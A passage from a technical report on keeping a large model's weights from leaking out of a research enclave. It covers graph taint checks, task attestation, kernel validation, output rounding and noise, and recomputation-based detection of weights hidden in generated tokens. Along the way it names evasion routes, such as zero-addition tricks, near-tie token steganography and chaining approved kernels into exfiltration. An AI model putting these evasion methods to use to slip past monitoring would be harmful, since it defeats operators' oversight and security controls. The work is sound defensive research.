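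The tool can't yet handle models whose array sizes depend on the data, or models that build their calculation as they run. These limits would matter less in an enclave, where the operator can require fixed shapes and refuse any operation the tool has no rule for. But the proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph correctly and that nothing leaks through data stored between runs, so checking the graph doesn't remove the need to trust the software that compiles and runs it.

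### Labelling the weights

The Batch Isolation Checker can treat weights as neutral because its purpose is to protect users from one another, but an enclave has to protect the weights from its users. The check could be adapted by labeling the weights secret and the researcher's inputs neutral, but then almost everything would get the secret label. In the example above, the first operation combines both users' numbers with *W*, so both versions of the graph would fail. A graph that outputs a model's accuracy score would fail, as would one that outputs a full copy of its weights. No useful graph satisfies noninterference, so the adapted check would flag them all.

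A brief search found no published checker that labels a graph's weights as the secret. The existing tool could still be useful in an enclave that runs several researchers' requests in one batch, because it can prove that no researcher receives another's results.

More detailed labels would not reliably stop a graph's author from running one layer on its own. Suppose an operator numbers the 80 layers of a model and labels each layer's weights with its number. The logits would normally carry the label (1, 80), while an output labeled (40, 40) would show that the author had run layer 40 alone. If the operator therefore required every output to depend on layer 1, the author could meet the requirement by adding zero times a value from layer 1, which would not change the result. Labels record only what may have influenced a value, so the operator can use them to rule out an influence but not to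 confirm one.

Checking what an output means would be much harder than tracking what it depends on. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) proves that it is co-NP-complete in general to certify that no prompt can make a model produce protected content. So no efficient method can do this for every model unless P equals NP.

### Rules that a check can enforce

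An operator can instead use labels to control the route from the weights to an output. A simple design needs three labels:

- *public*, for the researcher's inputs and anything computed only from them;
- *raw*, for the stored weights;
- *model*, for values that the approved forward pass computes.

Inside the approved forward pass, an operation may combine raw weights with other values, and the result gets the model label. Anywhere else, the checker refuses a graph if any operation takes raw weights as input. It also refuses any output with the raw label. A few requests show the effect:

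| Requested output | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| average length of the questions | public | accept |
| accuracy on 1,000 questions | model | accept |
| activations of one layer | model | accept if the size is approved |
| a weight matrix | raw | refuse |
| the sum of all weights in a layer | refused before it gets a label | refuse |

The last request could be legitimate, because some researchers study the weights themselves. They would need either an exception or a function that the security team had reviewed.

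The simplest way to enforce the first rule is never to let researchers refer to the weights. Trusted software can supply the whole forward pass, and the researcher's graph can connect to it at approved points, much as NNsight's intervention graphs do. If researchers submit the forward pass themselves, the checker has to compare it with the approved version, operation by operation. Requiring an exact match keeps this comparison simple, because deciding whether two differently written calculations always give the same result is far harder.

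The operator also has to forbid graphs from selecting or reshaping weights directly, while still allowing the forward pass to use those operations. A graph's author could evade a rule that checks only the immediate input of each operation by adding zero to a weight matrix before selecting part of it. With labels, the checker rejects the addition itself, and the result of any operation the operator does allow on raw weights keeps the raw label.

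Output size is easier to check. An output can reveal at most the number of values multiplied by the bits per value, and the operator can deduct that figure from the researcher's bit budget before the graph runs. For example, 1,000 scores count as 32,000 bits if stored as 32-bit numbers, or 8,000 bits if stored as 8-bit numbers.

Trusted software can reduce the maximum amount of information an output can leak by converting the output to one of an approved set of values. For example, if the output is supposed to be a count of correct answers, the software can round it to a whole number and force it into the range from 0 to 1,000. The output can then reveal less than 10 bits, even if a hostile graph has computed something other than the count.

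None of these rules stops a thief from reading the values that enter and leave a matrix and then solving for its entries. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes at least 4,096 independent pairs of input and output vectors, or about 33.6 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The route rules may therefore only double the data that a thief has to take out, although rounding errors could increase it further. If the graph's author may also set activations, they already know the inputs and need only the outputs, so the amount is no longer doubled. A limit on the total data leaving the enclave is therefore still needed.

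### Composition attacks by a compromised host

Checking a graph before it runs is useful only if the hardware then runs the graph that passed. An ordinary computer, called the host, controls the AI chips. Its operating system and drivers load the operations onto each chip and schedule them. The threat model so far assumes that this software works as intended, but the draft SL5 standard also considers an attacker who controls the host.

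Such an attacker may not need to alter any operation. Thiergart and colleagues address this in SI-7(15), their extension of NIST's control on code authentication. The standard requires a signature on each operation, but the signature shows only that somebody approved the operation, not that it belongs at that point in the calculation. For example, nearly every workload needs an operation that copies data, and its signature stays valid whether it copies a finished result or a block of weights.

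The standard therefore requires protection against composition attacks, in which the host arranges small approved operations into a way of removing data. It suggests two remedies:

- The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, allows operations to run only in an approved sequence.
- Workloads use only fused kernels, which combine several operations, after someone has verified that the kernels do not leak data individually or in combination.

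Thiergart and colleagues found that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent these attacks. They advise laboratories to involve chip manufacturers while chips are still being designed, because new hardware security features take years to develop.

### Approved task sequences

The standard cites one research design for enforcing a sequence, *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). It modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a chip for training and running AI models, so that the chip can protect a model from the chip's host. The design is meant to prevent several attacks, including a host command that copies part of the model's parameters into the results. *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, describes a closely related design and also reports the measured effect on training.

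Both designs involve a model provider, who owns the weights, and a data provider, who supplies the inputs. Each shares a secret key with the chip. They use the keys to compute authentication codes, short tags that nobody can forge without the key. The process, called task attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and the code of each operation, and computes a tag for the operations in their intended order.
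2. The host copies the encrypted model to the chip and queues the tasks. Each task gives the memory address of the operation to run.
3. The data provider computes tags for the list of addresses and for the model provider's tag.
4. When the host gives the command to start, the chip cuts off the host's access to the chip's memory and task queue.
5. The chip recomputes the tags from the queued tasks and the loaded operations, and stops if they don't match.
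6. If they match, the chip decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the results before the host can read them.

Suppose the approved sequence is to copy in the data, multiply two matrices and copy out the result. If the host adds a second copy operation, the queue contains four addresses instead of three, so the tag no longer matches and the weights stay encrypted. The chip also doesn't allow an output to use memory that is already occupied, so the host can't label the weights as the result.

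The protection added little time in most of the tests:

| Workload | Added time |
|---|---|
| running Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-8B, inputs of about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| running GPT-Neo-125M, inputs of about 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| running GPT-Neo-125M, inputs of 50 tokens | 16.03% |
| training NanoGPT-162M, a small language model | 0.16% |
| training ResNet-152, an image classifier | 0.0003% |

The overhead is proportionally larger for small models and short inputs because the model's own calculation takes so little time. These figures leave out setup time, which includes locking the memory, attesting the tasks and decrypting the weights. For GPT-Neo, these steps added about 0.17 seconds and made loading 50% to 71% slower. A chatbot service sets up the model once and then answers many requests. In an enclave, each new research graph has a new sequence to attest, so the operator might have to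 repeat at least part of the setup each time.

The prototype also protects only one chip, while the largest models run on many at once. Dhar and colleagues note that encrypting the large amounts of data passed between chips would need dedicated hardware.

Task attestation does not show that the approved sequence is safe. In the GuardAIn paper, Dhar and colleagues exclude leaks through faulty operation code and model theft through repeated queries. If a laboratory approves a graph that returns a weight matrix, the chip will verify the sequence and return the matrix.

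### Fused kernels and Honeycomb

A kernel is a compiled program that runs on an AI chip, usually to carry out one operation. A fused kernel carries out several operations in a single program, so the host cannot insert another operation between them. Fusing kernels also leaves fewer combinations to verify, since 100 separate kernels can form 10 billion sequences of five, while three fused kernels can form only 243. Thiergart and colleagues expect that fusing kernels would not require chip manufacturers' cooperation, but they warn that it may be more complicated for a laboratory to implement.

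Static analysis can prove some useful properties of kernels. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, built a system that lets programs that do not trust each other share an AMD graphics processor. Before a kernel may run, a validator analyses its machine code and proves that:

- the kernel never reads a register, a small store inside the processor, before it has been given a value;
- every access to memory stays within the regions where the kernel is allowed to read or write;
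- the kernel starts at its proper entry point and jumps only to valid places in its own code.

To prove the second property, the validator expresses each memory address as a formula and calculates the range of values it can take. One example kernel in the paper fills an array using 128 groups of 256 threads, which are copies of the program that run in parallel. Each thread writes at most one 4-byte number, so the kernel can reach no further than 128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes from the start of the array. The validator can approve the kernel on condition that the permitted region extends at least that far from the start of the array. Trusted software checks this condition when the kernel launches, using the actual starting address.

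The method works well because most kernels access memory in regular patterns. If a kernel reads an address from another array, the validator may not be able to calculate the address's range, and the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel. Mai and colleagues needed no such checks to run the image classifier ResNet18 or the language model BERT. Language model workloads ran about 2% slower under Honeycomb.

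Mai and colleagues also kept the trusted code base small. They left out automated theorem provers, which could have analysed more complicated kernels but can add hundreds of thousands of lines of trusted code. Since the validator checks the finished machine code, its guarantees do not depend on the compiler. The graphics driver is not part of the trusted code either. While building the system, the team found five security faults in AMD's driver, which its developers have since fixed.

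Honeycomb proves where a kernel may read and write, but not what information its results contain. A kernel that may read the weights and write to the output area can copy one to the other and still pass all three tests. To rule out leaks from a fused kernel, a validator would also have to prove that the kernel computes only the approved function. An enclave with a validator like Honeycomb's would still need a trusted compiler, because a faulty one could turn an approved graph into a kernel that uses memory correctly but returns the wrong data.

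### Training and interpretability research

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether approved sequences and fused kernels are practical for the work an enclave has to support, including training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Ordinary inference is the easiest case because it repeats the same calculation. Training also repeats a fixed cycle. For GuardAIn, Dhar and colleagues combined the whole cycle into one graph, including the forward pass, the calculation of how each weight should change, and the update. But the largest model they trained had 162 million parameters.

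These remedies suit interpretability research much less well, because its calculations change from one experiment to the next. A short list of approved sequences would exclude most new experiments. Fused kernels keep intermediate values inside the kernel, and researchers often want to study those values. A laboratory could build kernels that return selected activations, but it would have to choose the activations in advance.

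A graph checker could make approved sequences more flexible if it automatically signed each graph that passed and the signature also covered the order of the graph's operations. The chip could then refuse to run any unsigned sequence. The checker and the signing key would have to be on a machine that the compromised host could not control. This would stop the host from changing a researcher's graph, but it would not stop a researcher from designing a graph that leaks weights through outputs the checker allows.

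## Inspecting, altering and recomputing outputs

After a permitted graph has run, the operator can inspect the result, reduce its precision or repeat the calculation before anything leaves the enclave. Inspections range from checking only the result's form to confirming every bit of it, but even the strongest does not stop a researcher who designed the graph to return the weights.

### Format checks

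A format check tests whether a result has the number type, array shape, value range and number of arrays that the operator expects. For example, if a researcher switches off each of a layer's 32 attention heads in turn and counts the model's correct answers to 1,000 questions, the software accepts only 32 whole numbers between 0 and 1,000. These counts can carry at most 319 bits, compared with 1,024 bits for 32 unrestricted 32-bit numbers.

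A refusal affects that figure because it counts as one more possible result. The figure also depends on how computers store values, since some values can be written in several ways. The usual 32-bit floating-point format has more than 16 million bit patterns that all mean "not a number", so the software should convert every value to a single standard form before releasing it.

Format checks are reliable and take little compute, but they don't show what the numbers represent. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has the same shape as one layer's activations for 4,096 tokens, if each token has 4,096 values. A range wide enough for the activations will usually include the weights as well.

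### Filters for improbable text

A statistical filter looks for results that differ from ordinary ones. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, an online post, proposes such a filter for services that send out text. A small language model reads all outgoing data as if it were text and calculates its perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds it. For *n* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*,

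perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*).

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices each time. Weights sent as raw data would look like gibberish and have a far higher perplexity, so a perplexity filter would block or flag them.

The filter is still useful if it raises many false alarms. If the operator lets 100 MB of flagged data through each day, a thief using only that allowance needs 20,000 days to remove 2 TB. The small model also takes little compute to run, and it can check the data after replies are sent to avoid delaying them.

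Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that natural language leaves many choices open, so an attacker who controls the choice of tokens can hide data in text that still looks probable. The second was that the small model can help compress any text to which it assigns high probability, so the operator would do better to lower the bandwidth limit as described earlier. The author replied that an attacker may control only some of the machines, that the filter reduces how much data each token can hide, and that an operator can filter the text and then compress it. The case for compression remains stronger, because a limit on bits holds even if nobody recognises the hidden data.

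Most results from a graph enclave are arrays of numbers, which a language model can do little to help inspect. An operator could compare their averages, spread and correlations with those of earlier activations. This would catch a careless thief who passed off a weight matrix as activations, but a graph's author can change these statistics before the numbers leave the enclave. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that data can be hidden in sufficiently random results so that no efficient inspector can distinguish them from ordinary results.

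### Human review in health research

A person can judge whether a result makes sense as an answer to the researcher's question. Health researchers in England already work under this kind of review on OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying patients' records. They send their code to the data and never see the individual records. Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes how results leave the platform:

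1. The researcher views the results inside the secure environment and removes anything that might identify a patient.
2. The researcher fills in a form that explains each file and the precautions taken.
3. Two trained checkers grade each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.
4. The researcher makes any changes and submits the files again.
5. The files leave once both checkers have approved them.

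A weight enclave would have to leave out the viewing step for researchers outside it, because whatever they can see has already left.

The checkers work from written rules. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated data with small numbers suppressed, and it forbids results that identify patients, doctors or individual practices. Requests must not be too large, and users who repeatedly break the rules can lose access. Format checks come first. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* restricts file types, file sizes and the number of rows in a table. The Honest Broker Service, which gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, also rejects outputs that are not easily understood (HBS, 2026). A similar rule in an enclave would make the person who requested an odd array responsible for explaining it.

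Checkers can treat such rules as fixed or as guidelines. OpenSAFELY treats them as guidelines and asks researchers for the context of each result. The Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) says this takes longer and requires specialist training, but gives researchers more flexibility. In an enclave, that flexibility would also help a spy who could give a persuasive explanation for an output.

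The workload of checking outputs is manageable for health research. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with a median of five files each. The checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven. About 95% of the 75 reviews they timed took less than half an hour.

Interpretability researchers would submit far more. If 20 of them ran 50 graphs a day each, and two checkers each spent ten minutes on every result, the laboratory would need about 42 full-time checkers. Researchers would also wait hours or days for results they now see in seconds.

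The contents of the results are a bigger problem. A health researcher typically requests tables and graphs, in which a checker can spot a suspiciously small count. A checker has no similar way to tell a stolen weight from an activation, and nobody can read a million numbers. Human review therefore suits small final results, such as the tables for a publication, much better than the raw data of daily research.

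The review of health data outputs is also aimed largely at accidents. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) justifies checking largely by evidence that researchers make mistakes in protecting confidentiality. It recommends that a second person check each output after the first reviewer. This should catch many accidents, but there is less reason to expect it to stop somebody who designs results to pass review. The paper also mentions data services that check only a random selection of outputs or limit how much material can leave, and notes that nobody knows how effective these measures are.

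### Rounding

OpenSAFELY's checkers cannot keep track of every earlier release that someone might combine with a new one. Its *Updated disclosure control guidance* therefore requires researchers to round their counts as well as remove small ones. Suppose one table shows 47 patients with an illness and another, which leaves out one person, shows 46. The difference reveals that this person has the illness. Rounding to the nearest ten hides the difference because both counts become 50.

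Rounding inside an enclave also reduces the number of bits that leave it. Converting a result from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts the maximum information it can reveal to a quarter. The 20 GB of activations in the earlier example, stored at two bytes per value, would shrink to 10 GB as 8-bit numbers.

Rounding activations to eight bits gives the researcher less precise values. Eight bits can represent 256 values, so if activations range from −10 to 10, neighbouring values are about 0.08 apart. The researcher can still see which activations are large, but if switching off an attention head changes an activation by 0.01, the rounded value will usually stay the same.

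A researcher can get around this by calculating the change inside the enclave and rounding it on a finer scale. But the same freedom lets a thief request the digits that rounding removed from an earlier result. Each request still uses up 8 bits per number, so rounding limits how much of an exact value one request can reveal, but it doesn't keep the value secret. Trusted software has to do the rounding after the graph finishes.

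### Noise

The software can also add a random number to each value before releasing it. If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), a formula from information theory limits what each released number can carry:

bits per number ≤ ½ log₂(1 + signal ÷ noise).

The signal-to-noise ratio here is a ratio of variances, which grow with the square of the typical size. Noise with a typical size one thousandth of the signal's therefore gives a ratio of a million.

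| Typical size of the noise, compared with the signal | Signal ÷ noise | Most bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| one thousandth | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| one hundredth | 10,000 | 6.6 |
| one tenth | 100 | 3.3 |
| equal | 1 | 0.5 |
| ten times as large | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The setting in the first row limits each 32-bit number to about 10 bits of information. It barely affects most research, because the numbers keep about three reliable digits. To lower that limit to half a bit, the operator has to add noise as large as the signal, which makes a single number almost useless.

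These limits are averages, unlike the min-entropy measure used above for leakage. A thief might guess one number correctly by luck, but not the billions of numbers in a copy of the weights. The limits hold only if trusted software forces the values into a fixed range before the operator adds noise, because a graph's author could otherwise make the values so large that the noise no longer matters. The author must also be unable to predict the noise, or they could subtract it.

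Repeating a request weakens the protection only slowly. If signal and noise are equal, averaging the results of 100 identical requests raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 100. The author then has at most 3.3 bits about the requested number, although a bit budget that deducts half a bit per request would have fallen by 50 bits.

Adding noise can limit leakage with much less loss of accuracy if the enclave does the averaging. Suppose a researcher needs the average of 10,000 activations with an error of about 1% of the signal's typical size. They could receive all 10,000 values, each with noise as large as the signal, and average them outside the enclave, but this could reveal up to 5,000 bits. If the enclave calculates the average and then adds noise of 1% of the signal's typical size, the result is about as accurate and reveals at most 6.6 bits.

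### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the addition of noise into a release rule with a precise guarantee. It requires that no single record can change the probability of any result by much. If *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in one record, a randomised calculation *M* satisfies the rule when, for every set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

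A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0 the record has no effect, which is noninterference for that record. The ε values of separate releases add up, so an operator can give each researcher a privacy budget, much like a bit budget.

The rule works well for a set of private test questions. Changing one question alters the number of correct answers by at most one, so for ε = 0.5 the software can add Laplace noise with an average size of two questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, this noise changes the score by an average of 0.2 percentage points, which few researchers would mind. With this noise, any result is at most 1.65 times as likely with one version of a question as with another.

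Protecting a patient's record in the training data is harder, because the record affects the result only through the weights. It is hard to calculate how much one record changed a finished model, so developers don't know how much noise to add to its outputs. Those who want to guarantee this protection normally add noise during training instead.

Protecting the weights as a whole would require the rule to hold for any two sets of weights. Seeing a result could then raise an observer's chance of guessing the weights by a factor of at most e^ε, so the leakage would be at most 1.44 × ε bits. This is an excellent limit, but the results would reveal little about the model. Suppose that ε is 1 and a trained model scores above 90% in nine runs out of ten. Under the rule, a model with random weights would also have to appear to score above 90% in at least a third of its runs. A weaker version could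 treat each weight as one record and hide its influence, but it would not protect the combined information in billions of weights nearly as well, and that is what a thief wants.

### Recomputing a language model's replies

None of the controls described so far establishes that a result is correct. The operator can check this by rerunning the declared calculation on trusted machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues released in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, develops this idea for text services. They assume that an attacker controls the server running the model and hides parts of the weights in its choice of tokens.

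A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so a rerun could produce different text even if nobody tampered with the original. Recording the seed, the number from which the software generates all its random choices, makes those choices repeatable. Gumbel-Max sampling, a common method, adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and the seed produces the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the software picks the second token. A trusted machine using the same seed should pick it too. *DiFR*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the same comparison between original and recomputed tokens to let customers check whether a provider is running the model it advertises.

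In a scheme by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, a secure log stores every prompt, reply and seed. An isolated server selects some replies at random and checks each token against the one that the seed should produce. It can process a whole reply in a single pass, which takes much less computation than generating it. The attacker must not be able to predict the selection, alter the log or choose the seeds.

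Even honest reruns don't always match, because computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Chips add numbers in different orders under different conditions, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a rerun may pick the other one. About 98% of tokens still matched in the reruns.

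An attacker could hide data among the remaining mismatches. To limit how much, the researchers estimated which tokens ordinary rounding errors could have produced at each position. A position with only one possible token can't carry hidden data, and one with two can carry at most one bit. They tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited leakage to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with false alarms on fewer than one in 10,000 honestly generated tokens.

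At this rate, a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day could leak at most 5 GB a day. Leaking a 1 TB model would take 200 days instead of one, but a copy compressed to 20 GB could leak in four. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. According to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026), an attacker may be able to double that capacity, which would reduce the 200-fold slowdown to about 100-fold.

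### False alarms and patient attackers

If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of exactly one token in 10,000, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would trigger one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a rule under which the operator raises an alarm at the first token that the earlier scheme would class as dangerous. Between 98% and 100% of honest streams set off the alarm within 250 replies.

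They replaced this with a test that collects evidence across replies. It counts a reply as suspicious if it contains a mismatch that rounding errors are unlikely to explain, because the prescribed token won by a clear margin. The evidence starts at 1, and after each reply the test multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 for a suspicious reply and 0 otherwise, *q* is an upper estimate of the share of honest replies that look suspicious, and λ controls the size of the bet. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and any other reply halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. The full test averages seven of these calculations with different margins and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If honest traffic keeps resembling the calibration traffic, the chance of a false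 alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

The test caught every simulated attacker who did not know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seeds could restrict their changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught all the attackers who did this at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model mismatched on 1.65% of tokens, compared with 0.55% for Qwen3-32B, so the attackers' changes were harder to distinguish from honest mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that verification can limit the channel but not remove it, and that slow leaks still threaten small secrets.

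### Exact recomputation

The cover disappears if a rerun reproduces every bit. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from conditions that nobody recorded. The paper won the best paper award at an ICML 2026 workshop on AI governance, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Cankaya's employer.) To repeat a calculation exactly, the operator needs to know:

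- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the work was divided among chips;
- the versions of all the software;
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step.

With these fixed, repeated runs gave identical results on ordinary inference software, without special settings that slow it down. Results varied for some models with weights compressed to integers, because their software let parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished.

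Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four kinds of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced parts of the open model Qwen3-4B exactly, including 71 million intermediate values in a test of one attention block. The work covers only inference on Nvidia chips. Training more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose alternatives.

Exact matching would be especially valuable for a graph enclave because its results contain many numbers. If a verifier had to tolerate differences in the last 3 bits of each value, an attacker who controlled the machine could hide 3.75 GB in a result with 10 billion activations. Rounding those bits away before release would remove most of this space, and an exact rerun would remove all of it. The operator runs both machines, so recording the conditions needed for an exact rerun should be fairly easy.

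Checking only a sample of outputs would be riskier for tensors than for text. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Sampling works when a theft is spread over many replies, but a single large set of activations could hold a 20 GB copy of a model. The operator would have to rerun such a result before releasing it, which would take roughly as much compute as the original calculation.

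A verifier that is a second machine with the same software reproduces the first machine's rounding, but also any fault or backdoor in that software. Independently written software that imitates the first machine avoids this problem but runs much more slowly.

### Counting what a rerun cannot explain

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another ICML 2026 paper, generalises the comparison. It addresses agreements between parties who don't trust each other's hardware. All traffic from one party's computers passes through a device that records cryptographic fingerprints of it, called commitments, which prevent later changes. The other party then picks outputs at random and asks for a demonstration that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

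The standard measure of how badly a calculation predicts a token is the number of bits the token would take up under the ideal coding described earlier. A token predicted with 99% confidence takes up only about 0.015 bits. The total across all the output tokens limits how much data from an undeclared calculation the outputs can contain. The paper describes the design, possible attacks and a plan for a prototype.

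### When the honest result is the leak

All these methods check whether the released result matches the declared calculation. They are useful if an attacker controls the host computer and replaces a finished result with a block of weights. But the main adversary of a graph enclave is the person who writes the graph, who can leak weights even when the computer runs the graph correctly.

The earlier graph multiplied the matrix [[2, −1], [0, 3]] by (1, 0) and correctly returned (2, 0), the first column of the weights. A trusted machine that runs the same graph gets the same output, bit for bit. Recomputation proves that the declared graph ran, but it doesn't catch this leak because the graph's correct output contains weights.

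Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude theft through honest outputs, which they discuss as distillation and say needs entirely different defences. A graph that returns weights also leaks the model through honest outputs, but much more efficiently than distillation, because the graph's author receives the parameters themselves and doesn't have to train a model.

Recomputation can test what a result means only if the operator runs something other than the submitted graph, such as a reviewed function that calculates the model's accuracy. But if the operator has such a function, releasing its result without ever running the researcher's version would be simpler.

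## Five research requests put to the three controls

A reviewed scoring function is enough when researchers ask for accuracy scores, but they also ask for results that are much harder to standardise. The five ordinary requests below show how far graph checks, output inspection and a bandwidth limit can together protect the weights. All five concern a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and a trillion weights, arranged in 10,000 matrices of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns each. The enclave lets out at most 27 MB a day, so that a 20 GB compressed copy of the weights would take two years to leak.

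### A benchmark score

A researcher wants to test a new version of the model on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, with 200 questions in each of 50 subjects. The result is one count of correct answers per subject:

50 × 4 bytes = 200 bytes.

Almost any weight can affect these counts, but only by turning a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. A graph check can confirm that the model's part of the calculation matches the approved forward pass and that the output has 50 numbers. The laboratory must supply the scoring function for the check to confirm that these numbers are counts of correct answers, but one reviewed function can serve every multiple-choice test.

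An inspector can read the whole result. Forcing each count into the range from 0 to 200 lowers the most information the result can reveal from 1,600 bits to 383. The inspector can also compare the counts with those of the previous version and ask about a subject whose count fell from 170 to 3. The cap would let 135,000 such results leave each day, so it doesn't hinder the researcher. A thief would need at least 100 million of them to collect 20 GB.

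### Logits over an evaluation set

Another researcher wants to know how confident the model is, and asks for all the logits at the point where it answers each of 1,000 questions:

1,000 × 32,000 × 2 bytes = 64 MB.

This would use up the whole laboratory's allowance for 2.4 days. The cap keeps the whole model safe for two years but protects its last layer for only about 24 days. In that time, ten requests of this size would supply 10,000 independent sets of logits, from which an observer can recover the last layer up to an invertible matrix.

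An approved graph protects the other layers better, because published attacks cannot recover most of a large model's weights from the logits of the developer's own forward pass.

The laboratory knows the last layer, so an inspector can check that each set of 32,000 numbers in the result is the product of that layer and some hidden state, apart from rounding. A block of weights released in place of logits would almost certainly fail this test. Logits computed from a tampered hidden state would pass, so the test can't replace the check on the forward pass.

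Researchers often need much less than they ask for. On a four-choice test with 1,000 questions, the logits of the answer letters take up only 1,000 × 4 × 2 bytes = 8 kB.

### Activations for a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few recurring patterns, which researchers then try to interpret. Training one takes a great many examples. For a billion tokens and one layer with 10,000 activations per token, the request comes to

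1,000,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 TB.

The requested activations are ten times the size of the model at 16 bits per weight. They come from partway through the forward pass, so fewer calculations separate them from the weights. If the researcher also receives the values that enter the layer's matrices, 10,000 independent examples are enough to solve for a matrix, and this request has 100,000 times as many.

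A graph check can establish which layer the activations come from, how many there are, and that the researcher did not set any of them. An inspector can check little more than the format and rough statistics of ten trillion numbers. Exporting the data under the cap would take 2,000 years, so the cap blocks the research as well as theft.

### The singular values of a weight matrix

Some researchers study the weights directly. A matrix stretches some vectors more than others, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The matrix [[2, −1], [0, 3]] from the earlier examples has the singular values 3.26 and 1.84. For one of the model's matrices, the result is

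10,000 × 4 bytes = 40 kB.

The matrix has 100 million weights. Its singular values don't specify the directions in which it stretches, and infinitely many matrices share the same singular values, so these values are far from a copy of the matrix.

The rules for taint labels forbid this graph, so the laboratory would have to offer a reviewed function instead. That function should accept only whole matrices as stored, because the singular value of a one-entry matrix is that entry's absolute value.

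An inspector has an unusually good test for such a function, because the squares of the singular values must add up to the same total as the squares of all the matrix's entries. In the small example, 10.6 + 3.4 and 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 both equal 14. The laboratory can also calculate the total leak in advance. The singular values of all 10,000 matrices take up 400 MB, or 15 days of the allowance, and requesting them again reveals nothing new until the weights change.

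### A fine-tuned adapter

The last researcher has fine-tuned the model on legal documents by training an adapter and wants to take the adapter out. A common design adds two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. If the adapter modifies 400 matrices and each thin matrix measures 10,000 by 8, its size is

400 × 2 × 10,000 × 8 × 2 bytes = 128 MB.

The adapter depends on the weights because each training step uses them to calculate how to change the adapter. If the laboratory supplies the training loop and the researcher supplies only documents and a few settings, a graph check can confirm that the approved loop ran. If the researcher writes the training code, that code could store almost anything in the adapter's 64 million numbers.

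An inspector can attach the adapter to the model and test whether it improves the model's answers to legal questions. An adapter can pass this test and still carry other data in the last digits of its numbers. Exporting the adapter under the cap would take almost five days, and a thief would need at least 156 adapters of this size to collect 20 GB.

The researcher rarely needs to take the adapter out of the enclave, though, because it works only with the model, which stays there. A label for the stored adapter and a table of test scores would usually be enough.

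### Which control protects which result

| Request | Size | Route from the weights | What a graph check can establish | What an inspector can see | Time to leave at 27 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| benchmark score | 200 bytes | forward pass, then scoring | forward pass and size; meaning only with reviewed scoring | range and plausibility | under 1 second |
| logits for 1,000 questions | 64 MB | forward pass | the whole calculation | fit with the last layer | 2.4 days |
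| activations for a sparse autoencoder | 20 TB | part of the forward pass | layer, size and absence of changes | format and rough statistics | 2,000 years |
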